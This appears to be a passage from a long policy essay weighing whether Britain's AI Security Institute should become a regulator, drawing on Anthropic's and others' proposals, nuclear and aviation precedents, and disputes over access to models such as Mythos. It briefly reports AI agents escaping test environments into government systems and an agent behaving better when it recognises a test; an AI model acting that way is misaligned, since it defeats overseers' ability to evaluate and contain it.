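These plans go far beyond a power to delay a dangerous launch. If Kelly's 2024 comparison was right, the training threshold is about the amount of computing used to train most models then on sale. ControlAI would also prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Read literally, that last rule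 might outlaw much of those companies' current work. The UK institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The New York Times, and would need many more to run three licensing systems.

A British petition that opened in May 2025 called for the UK institute to have legal authority to test models before public release and "block those that pose a threat", with teams inside other regulators to help oversee each sector. The petitioners thought these powers would also protect the institute's impartiality and help it survive. An early copy, Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), shows only 15 signatures, so the petition is poor evidence of public demand. Ritchie cites a later poll in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator, but that doesn't settle whether the institute should become one.

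Amodei's support is more surprising, because the government could use the power he proposes to block his own company's products. He says Anthropic previously favoured transparency laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. By June 2026, after Mythos, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve. Under his proposal, an outside body would test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. It could do so only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

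Amodei's proposal supports a power over releases more clearly than it supports giving that power to an institute. A government agency could do the testing, as the FAA does, or the government could authorise private organisations to do it. He does not ask for the US centre to become this regulator.

*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) describes in detail how an agency could be given power over releases. The rules would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The agency could fine a developer, ban its further releases until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options and accepts that governments might start with lighter enforcement. Anthropic may benefit from rules that burden its rivals more,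 but it would also be one of the first companies whose releases the agency could stop.

Other developers prefer weaker or slower controls. Under the plan OpenAI had published eight days earlier, an outside evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, and would have to pass the body's tests only after it had shown that the tests worked. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, said that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard", according to TechCentral.

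### Capture, mistakes and grudging compliance

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, a problem known as capture. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes a similar danger for advisory institutes, which need good relations with companies to get access to their models. An institute that could demand access would have less reason to fear offending developers. But companies would also have more reason to influence it, and funding it through industry fees, as ControlAI suggests, might make it more dependent on those companies.

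Anthropic proposes several protections for outside evaluators. Evaluators could wait for a period before taking industry jobs, and a common fund could pay them so that none relied on a single developer. The government could also assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, which would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. A single government institute could adopt the first two protections, but random assignment requires more than one evaluator.

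The institute might also block a model that was safe enough to release. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models over a flaw whose severity the company disputed. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so a mistaken order can hurt the public as well as the developer. But the government acted without a regulator or a settled procedure, and Just Security suggests the episode may strengthen the case for a more stable system. A new regulator would not remove the existing export powers, but it could give officials a more careful way to act.

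Anthropic would limit the risk of mistakes by requiring the agency to seek its remedies in court. In an emergency, the agency might impose a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set time. Another option would let the agency act only on specified violations, such as inadequate testing or an independent evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of a model's risk.

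Under these protections, the institute in the invented case would need the temporary order, because an ordinary lawsuit would be unlikely to finish by Monday. An institute that both tested models and decided on releases would also conflict with the rule against acting on its own assessment, unless the law treated its test as the independent evaluation. Stronger protections for developers against the institute's mistakes therefore reduce what Congress or Parliament gains from giving both jobs to one body.

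A harder objection to answer is that developers would give a regulator only what the law required, since no law can make an engineer mention a suspicion she hasn't written down. Still, the law could require a great deal. The Ada Lovelace researchers wanted officials to have access to models, training data and documentation. Anthropic would let evaluators see its unredacted risk reports and most capable models and expect reasonable answers to their questions. It would also protect employees who reported serious dangers.

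With legal powers, an institute would probably get more information from reluctant developers and perhaps less from willing ones. That tradeoff looks better if a reluctant developer is likely to build the most dangerous model. Because Ritchie takes the possible loss of candour seriously, he would keep the UK institute separate from the regulator and strictly limit what information the two could share.

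## The case for a separate regulator advised by the institute

Ritchie and several others think somebody should be able to stop a dangerous release, but preferably not the institute. They think the institute should keep testing and advising, and a new regulator should act on its findings. In November 2026 the Commons committee recommended this arrangement for Britain.

### The Commons committee's plan

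The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, after months in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. The committee calls the UK institute's work "invaluable" but points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the developer and the government assess a risk differently.

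Under the committee's plan, ministers would use the institute's evidence to set the limits, and a new statutory regulator would enforce them. The regulator would have powers over training, deployment and services. It could also pause high-risk testing and require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, according to the Society for Computers and Law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

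The power over training and testing matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. A regulator that could only block releases would have had no authority over the internal test that led to the Hugging Face breach. But the committee acknowledges that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies, which are outside Britain's legal reach. A British power to pause training might therefore apply to few advanced models for now, while a power over deployment would at least cover services that companies offer to British customers.

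Developers of designated high-risk systems would also face a new assessment whenever a system's abilities, safeguards or use changed materially. This would help with the "bait-and-switch" that worried the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024.

The committee credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says both "must be protected and strengthened". With a separate regulator, developers could keep dealing with the institute much as they do now. The committee also argues that testers should not decide what is too dangerous. They can report that an agent took over a mock hospital network in four of twenty attempts, but whether that is too dangerous is partly a political question, because it depends on what else the agent is good for and who would suffer from an attack. If the testers also made the decision, a developer could suspect them of choosing a test to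 justify it. The committee wants companies, the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who enforces them.

By December 2026 Britain had the advisers for such a system but no regulator. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, shows the Prime Minister quoting a letter he had received from the institute the day before. In it, the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham promised to publish the letter that afternoon. The warning reached the Prime Minister and the public in about a day, but there was no regulator to act on it.

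10 Downing Street announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and offered developers the institute's help with independent evaluation. Ministers had not ruled out a regulator. Narayan (2026) told Byrne in a September letter that they were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". ITPro reported that in October ministers were exploring changes to a cyber security bill.

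### Other British proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute asked for a dedicated regulator four months before the committee did. Its report of 13 July 2026, summarised by MLex, said the UK institute had world-class technical capacity but was "disconnected from regulatory action". The regulator it proposed would compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release, and intervene when someone identified a harm.

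An institute could benefit from a regulator's power to compel access to models without holding that power itself. If a developer stopped sharing its models, the regulator could order it to hand them to the institute, though the institute might prefer to seek voluntary access first. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to unreleased models has been under threat.

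In 2025, academics proposed a principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. A principles-based law sets out what developers must achieve and leaves them to work out how. For example, it might require a developer to keep the risk of its model helping a biological attack acceptably low, and to defend its methods to the regulator. Such a law would avoid the problem Kelly raised with fixed computing thresholds. But developers would find it harder to know in advance what would satisfy the regulator. The regulator would also need staff who could judge whether a safety argument was sound, so it would probably depend more on the institute's expertise than a regulator with a checklist would.

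Supporters and opponents of a separate regulator often agree that the institute should stay out of enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making the UK institute an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. It would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments, but not regulate. Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, praised the institute in a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026). He opposed a single AI regulator and wanted existing regulators to apply shared principles and balance these against their duties to support growth and innovation.

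Harper's approach suits harms that arise when a bank or hospital uses AI, because banks and hospitals already have regulators. It is weaker for a model that could help hackers attack them, because sector regulators would get involved only after the model's release. Parliament could meet his concern about growth by giving a new regulator the same duty.

### Other ways to divide the work

Hassabis's plan of July 2026 would put an industry-funded standards body, under government oversight, in charge of the tests. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on something like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that American brokerage firms pay to write rules for them and inspect them, and it can fine them or bar them from the business.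 A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

An industry body could probably pay higher salaries than a civil service can, and it would know the technology well. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so one of them could dominate the body more easily than any firm could dominate FINRA, which oversees more than 3,000. These companies would also supply most of the body's money and much of its expertise, and they would be judging their direct competitors. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. An industry body might manage this if the government could overrule it quickly, which would require officials who understood the tests.

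A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would use licensed private auditors. In November 2026, an expert panel advising California governor Gavin Newsom recommended a similar system for the state. One of the panel's four members was Rob Reich, formerly of the US institute. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and officials could order a dangerous model to shut down in an emergency. This would split the roles much as the Commons committee would, but with private testers.

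Auditors have reasons to please developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep getting work. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel therefore suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of auditors that lost their independence or technical skill. Even independent auditors would lack the secret knowledge that certain tests require, so a government institute would probably still have to run those tests.

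Congress could also make testing by the US centre compulsory without giving it, or anyone else, the power to block a release. The centre would no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access. Developers would have less to fear from it than from a licensing agency, and a faulty test could not keep a harmless model off the market. But officials who found a serious problem would still have to ask the developer to wait, or use a law written for another purpose, as they did with export controls in June 2026. Compulsory testing would close the second of the Commons committee's ten gaps, the lack of legal access to models, but not the seventh, the lack of power to halt deployment.

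Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues for a dedicated American regulator in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. Amodei's latest outline for legislation also pairs independent testing with a government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Sunstein would prefer a commission of about five members to a single head, because a group deliberates more. In principle he would also make it independent of the president to reduce political pressure, but after recent Supreme Court decisions he thinks Congress probably lacks the authority to do so. A president could promise not to remove commissioners without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. An American regulator could therefore be separate from the US centre while the same president controlled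 both.

### Would developers still be frank with the institute?

A separate regulator protects candour only if developers trust the separation. If the institute passed on everything an engineer told it, she would have as much reason to watch her words as she would with a single body. She could speak freely if it passed on nothing, but the institute would again be an adviser that nobody had to heed. Parliament would have to decide which information the institute passes on. Ritchie's strict limits would make frankness safer, but could also leave the regulator without the evidence it needs to act in time.

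One possible compromise would require the institute to report any test result that crossed a danger threshold set by ministers, but let it keep private any suspicions an engineer shared in conversation and use them to design better tests. In the invented case of the hospital network, the institute would tell the regulator how often the agent had succeeded and under what conditions, and the regulator would use its own powers to demand the final version. If an engineer had also mentioned that the agent behaved better when it recognised a test, the institute could repeat the test in a more realistic setting and pass on only the new result.

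This takes time, and in that example the launch is a week away. The law could make a formal warning from the institute trigger an automatic pause of a few days, which the regulator would then have to confirm or lift. But developers would notice that an institute able to trigger a pause effectively has regulatory power.

American aviation has used a similar compromise since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report promptly, except when these involve crimes or accidents. It brought in NASA because it expected pilots to be reluctant to confide in the agency that could take away their licences. The arrangement suggests that people will talk to a body with close links to their regulator if clear rules protect them. NASA can hide one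 pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could often guess which company an anonymous report described.

### Why persuasion may need a sanction

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators persuade best when everyone knows they can also impose sanctions. Supporters of the advisory model tend to take almost the opposite view, that sanctions threaten cooperation.

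Ayres and Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade companies to comply. If a company resists, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then perhaps a criminal charge, and at the top it can suspend or revoke the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite think companies comply for different reasons, and one company may have several. A regulator that punishes first will antagonise managers who wanted to do the right thing. But if it can only persuade, managers who comply only when it suits their interests will take advantage of it, and responsible managers will start to feel foolish when their rivals get away with breaking the rules.

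The middle of the pyramid matters because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely use it. Suppose a developer that cares only about money would gain £20 million by ignoring the institute and launching on time. A permanent ban would cost it £500 million, but it sees only a 1% chance of one. The expected cost is £5 million, so it launches. If the regulator could instead impose a two-week delay costing £30 million, and the developer thought this 80% likely, the expected cost would be £24 million and the developer would wait. The committee's regulator would have several intermediate powers like this, including the power to demand independent checks.

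If Ayres and Braithwaite are right, a separate regulator would make the institute's advice more persuasive without changing the institute's powers. But their argument is mainly about compliance, and supporters of the advisory model worry just as much about what information companies volunteer. With a regulator in place, a developer could follow the institute's advice more often but share less information with it.

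The pyramid also works best when the regulator and the company deal with each other repeatedly and early mistakes are tolerable. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the regulator may not get a second chance, so officials would have to start near the top of the pyramid. The Commons committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which fits this exception.

### A private adviser with a regulator behind it

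American nuclear power companies set up their own adviser, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect plants and write confidential reports, but it cannot fine a company or shut a reactor. The political scientist Joseph Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that executives took INPO seriously because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. INPO also used peer pressure by showing chief executives in private how their plants compared with everyone else's.

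Rees found that this pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner about its management, and the company's chairman and president stepped down in 1988. The case shows that a confidential adviser can be ignored for years. It also supports Ayres and Braithwaite fairly well, because INPO's criticism carried more weight once the NRC had acted.

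INPO's relationship with the NRC also suggests that an adviser can keep companies' trust while a regulator sees some of its work. NRC staff can read INPO's plant evaluations but do not normally keep copies. INPO gave the NRC other reports, on the causes of plant incidents, on condition that the NRC kept them confidential. A campaign group sued to get them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that companies volunteered if it was of a kind they did not normally publish. Companies could therefore be frank without the public reading what they had said, but this secrecy is a drawback if the adviser is a government institute that people expect to inform them.

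AI developers differ from the nuclear companies Rees studied, which mostly served their own regions and had little reason to race each other. An AI developer might gain customers from a rival's accident, at least a minor one. INPO also belonged to the industry, so managers took criticism from colleagues.

A regulator also doesn't always use its power. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner money had strongly influenced the delay. A separate AI regulator created by Parliament could be just as reluctant to delay an expensive launch.

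### Why France merged its expert institute with the regulator

France had a split much like the one the Commons committee wants, but ended it. Its nuclear safety institute, IRSN, assessed reactors and did research, while a separate authority, ASN, made the decisions. The government announced a merger in February 2023. The National Assembly resisted at first, but Parliament passed the law in 2024, and the combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

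The government wanted to build new reactors and keep old ones running longer, and it argued that a single body would decide faster. A merger would also bring scarce experts together and let the authorities communicate consistently in an emergency. Opponents, including many IRSN staff, feared that experts would soften their findings if they worked for the people who made the decisions. IRSN published its opinions, so outsiders could see when the regulator departed from its advice. Opponents also worried that experienced staff would leave during the reorganisation.

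As a compromise, the law required ASNR to distinguish the staff who assess a case from those who prepare the decision. Britain could similarly put testers and enforcers in one organisation, with a rule about what they may tell each other. That would shorten the handover when a launch is days away. But developers would have to trust the two groups to follow that rule while sharing a workplace and probably a boss.

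The merger is too recent to show whether it has made French reactors safer or less safe. It is also no guide to whether AI developers would stop cooperating, because French nuclear operators could never refuse assessment. Staffing is the more useful comparison. IRSN had roughly 1,700 employees and ASN about 500, so France had enough experts for two bodies and still decided to combine them. The UK institute had about 100 employees in May 2026. A separate British regulator would have to compete for the same small pool of people with the institute and with AI companies that pay much more. If it couldn't recruit enough people able to question the institute's tests, it would approve whatever the institute recommended, and developers would have good reason to treat the two as one.

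## Does having no powers win access to models?

Supporters of advisory institutes think developers give access more readily to a body that cannot punish them. The UK institute has had no powers since it opened in November 2023, but its access to unreleased models has changed. In its first months, most of the large developers kept new models from it. By the summer of 2026 nearly all of them were sharing, but in September Anthropic released a model without letting the institute test it. Because the institute never had powers, their absence can't explain these changes on its own, though it might still have been necessary for the access the institute did get.

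### Promises without terms

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. "Access" could have meant anything from a few technical documents to the model itself.

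The summit at Bletchley Park that November brought in more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The UK government (2023) announced that governments and developers there had recognised that they each had a role in testing "before and after models are deployed". But a company can recognise a role for governments without agreeing to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the UK institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, summarised the report in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without setting aside time for the institute to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very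 difficult to implement". A spokesperson for Meta argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. Others at the laboratories mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and slowing releases.

Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had ever promised anything definite. The newsletter's author replied that there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the companies had broken its spirit, but agreed that nobody could point to a specific written commitment.

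The companies' stated reasons have little to do with punishment. A trade secret can leak from an adviser as easily as from a regulator, and a two-week test causes the same delay whichever of them runs it. Meta objected to the institute's request as if it were foreign regulation, although the institute had said it was not a regulator. In 2024, either the institute's lack of powers did not reassure these companies enough, or other worries mattered more to them.

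### How access grew from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic soon changed course, and in June 2024 it gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute before release. The UK institute shared its results with the US institute. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US institute examine their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes published their findings but warned that they had had limited time.

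By autumn 2025 the access was deeper as well as earlier. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that both companies reported voluntary work with the British and American bodies, in which the developers provided "deep system access". Anthropic, for example, let the testers attack its models with different levels of protection, including none, and showed them how its filters had scored their attempts.

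The companies shared half-built safeguards with institutes that couldn't compel them to, and explained where they thought the weak points were. This is probably the best evidence for the advisory model. A law could require a developer to hand over a finished model, but it would be harder to write one that made engineers cooperate in this way.

But the companies also got free security testing, and they may have hoped to avoid a law. The British government was already planning "targeted, binding requirements" in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety.

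The UK institute's early work on Mythos in April 2026 resulted from these arrangements. Its results came out within a week of Anthropic's announcement, so it had probably received the model beforehand. For its July tests, it also received a version of Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the US centre, bringing the number of large developers working with it to five. Anthropic and OpenAI had already updated their 2024 agreements. Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. Again, the companies may have signed partly to make compulsory testing look unnecessary.

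Developers care how long testers have access to their models. The executive order of June 2026 asks for up to 30 days with a model. Officials had reportedly planned for 90 but gave way after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In August the White House settled the details of its review process with the companies but did not publish them, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how long American testers get.

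The US centre is also poor evidence that companies give a body access because they have nothing to fear from it. The centre has no powers itself, but it belongs to a government that used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. About two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI limited the release. When a White House official later described the companies' participation as "voluntary", The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasted this with what had happened to Anthropic. A developer that has seen a rival lose two products overnight has good reason to give the US centre access, regardless of its opinion of the centre's staff.

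### Why Britain could test Mythos and the EU could not

In April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. The EU AI Office, which can compel access, was still waiting for it. At first sight, this clearly supports the advisory model.

The comparison fails because when Anthropic chose its testers in April 2026, the AI Office had no more power to demand Mythos than the UK institute had. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Anthropic may have been wary of a body that would soon be able to fine it, but it could also have had several other reasons to prefer the UK institute.

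Other advisory institutes are a better comparison. Japan's and South Korea's cannot compel developers either, and Anthropic did not give them Mythos for safety testing in April, so having no powers is probably not enough to win access. Liz Kendall also told Reuters about foreign interest in the UK institute's methods, which suggests that it had something other advisory bodies lacked.

Skill is an obvious possible reason that developers give the institute access. Its staff come from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, and they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times. A developer gets more useful results from people like that than from an office that is still hiring, and every extra group with an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak.

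Security clearance may have mattered just as much for Mythos, which was good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. A list of what it could break into would be valuable to a hostile state. British and American intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the Second World War. The European Commission has no intelligence service of its own, and it answers to 27 governments. Anthropic, or officials in Washington, could reasonably have found it easier to trust London with such a test. This is an inference from how the institutions work, and Anthropic's reasons may have been different.

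Europe had some access. By July the European Commission was among the international users of Mythos 5, according to NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5*, although the American restrictions had left the future of their access undefined. A user's access may not be enough for safety testing, because users may receive the finished product with its filters on, and testers need a version without them to find out what the model can do.

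Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to cooperate. It can start with a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, and set a deadline. The request can cover documents that the Act requires developers to keep, such as descriptions of how they trained a model and, for the most capable models, how they tested it for dangerous behaviour. It can also cover anything else the Commission needs to check that a developer is obeying the law. If the answers are insufficient, or officials need to investigate a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include the source code.

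European officials tend to start with documents and get access to the model later if they need it. The British usually get the model first and then depend on the developer for the documents. The European powers also concern models that a company places on the EU market, so they suit a model already on sale better than one still in the laboratory. The British arrangement looks better for early warning when it works, while the European one looks better if a developer has stopped cooperating.

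### The White House asks developers to hold models back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on a Financial Times report, called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic had also left it out of the tests of Claude 3, but the decision still broke with recent practice. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

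Around the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro. The institute got one company's best model but not the other's within the same few days, so neither its skill nor its lack of powers can explain the difference.

An explanation came on 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The official called this "our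 policy with every new frontier model" and said one reason was that the companies were American. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the policy had a precedent in the June executive order's early preview for the US government. The policy also makes some sense. If a model can find unknown flaws in the computers that run a country's power stations, that country's government will want to repair them before anybody else gets the model. But the British had been testing such models for the same purpose, and delaying their access left less time to repair British systems.

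Anthropic seems to have gone along with the request. Its announcement had described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to bring in more partners, including foreign ones. When a developer refuses to share a model that later goes on general sale, the institute can still test it as a customer. It could not do that with Mythos 5.1, so it was worse off than after an ordinary refusal. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter.

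The news was awkward for Andy Burnham, who had gone to the United Nations in New York that week to argue for giving the institute a leading role in AI safety. British officials played down the effect and insisted the two countries were working closely together, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its policy and that American developers could again give Britain early access without trouble from the White House. Reuters carried the story the next day in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, confirmed it in a speech in London. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had been able to talk. When Bloomberg asked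 how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the loss of access and its return, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had already been withholding Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its report.

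The episode provides little evidence of whether developers prefer to deal with a body that can't punish them, because there is no sign that Anthropic feared the UK institute. It does show that the institute needs the goodwill of the US government as well as the developer's, and that it can win or lose the government's goodwill for reasons unrelated to how it treats companies. In June Britain asked Washington for an exemption from the export ban on Anthropic's models and failed to get one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In October it asked for something similar and succeeded, but an institute that plans its work months ahead can't rely on such requests being granted.

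### Would a British law have kept the access open?

Even if Parliament had already required developers to let the institute test every frontier model before offering it to British customers, the law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. Anthropic could therefore have obeyed both the law and the White House.

It might have helped with a model that Anthropic wanted to sell in Britain. The company would have had to postpone its British launch until the Americans had finished, which would have given it a commercial reason to argue Britain's case in Washington. The strength of that reason would depend on how much the company needed British customers. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 model releases, notes in its introduction that frontier developers have sometimes released models late in these markets, or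 not at all. Developers can therefore do without British customers for a while.

Parliament could go further and put the duty on any frontier developer with an office in Britain, wherever it sells its models. This might have made a difference in September, when the White House had only made a request, because a company can refuse a request more easily if it can say that another country's law leaves it no choice. But the US government could then have replaced the request with an order, as it had done in June with its export controls. Anthropic would have had to break either British or American law, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, which can shut down its main business. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes the broader problem that the US government has shown it can withdraw powerful models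 from service whenever it decides to.

A British legal power to require access would therefore have been much more useful in April 2024 than in September 2026. In 2024 three developers withheld their models for their own reasons, not because a foreign government told them to. If that happens again, a law could compel access, at least to models the company wants to sell in Britain. If the US government tells a company to withhold a model, diplomacy probably matters more than legislation.

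### Pilots, NASA and the regulator

American aviation is the best-known case of a government moving the collection of safety reports away from a regulator so that more people would report. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching to land near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

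The FAA began collecting reports of such mistakes in 1975, promising leniency, and in April 1976 it handed the work to NASA under the arrangement described earlier. Pilots who report a violation within ten days normally keep their protection from penalties even if the FAA learns of it another way. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

This fits the advisory argument closely in one respect. The FAA was already offering leniency and still thought it mattered who received the reports. An engineer with private doubts about her company's model is like a pilot who misread a chart, because each knows something that no inspector would think to ask about.

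But NASA only collects reports. It doesn't decide whether a new aircraft is safe to fly, so it doesn't need Boeing to give it access to one. The FAA examines new aircraft itself, and a manufacturer that refuses to cooperate can't get approval to sell them. American aviation uses voluntary reports to learn about mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden, and legal powers to get access to aircraft. The UK institute has to rely on goodwill for both information and access.

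The pilots' incentive also depends on the FAA's power to impose penalties, since NASA offers them protection from those penalties. A developer who confides in the UK institute gets no such protection because there is no penalty. If Britain created a regulator, it could offer developers the same bargain by treating problems more leniently when they were reported early to the institute. The precedent therefore supports having an adviser backed by a separate regulator more than it supports having an adviser alone.

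### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from a government that gave an institute the power to compel access and changed nothing else. If Congress made testing by the US centre compulsory, for example, the centre would still have the same staff and clearances, deal with the same companies, and have the threat of export controls in the background. Researchers could then see whether models arrived later than before, whether developers stopped removing the safeguards, and whether lawyers began to sit in on technical meetings. If little changed, it would be hard to argue that access depends on having no powers.

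A weaker test is possible sooner in Europe. Now that the AI Office has its powers, someone could compare the access a developer gives the office and the UK institute to the same model. If the UK institute kept getting the model weeks earlier and with fewer filters, that would support the case for staying advisory, though differences in skill and security clearance would need to be ruled out as the cause. Looking at what Japan's and South Korea's institutes received would help rule them out.

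Answering this question requires better records than governments publish now. The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by January 2026, but that total doesn't show how many it received before release or how long it had with them. For each model, the institute could publish when it asked for access, when it got access, how many working days it had, and whether it saw the final version and a version without safeguards. None of this would reveal how to misuse a model. Developers might object that it would expose their launch plans, but the institute could wait until after the release to publish.

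Engineers' frankness is harder to measure, because nobody can count what they choose not to say. The institute could record how many serious problems it first learned about from developers and how many from its own testers, and check whether the proportion changed after a new law. Researchers could also ask engineers who had left the companies what they had held back from the institute and who they had feared would hear about it.

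## Do developers act on findings they are free to ignore?

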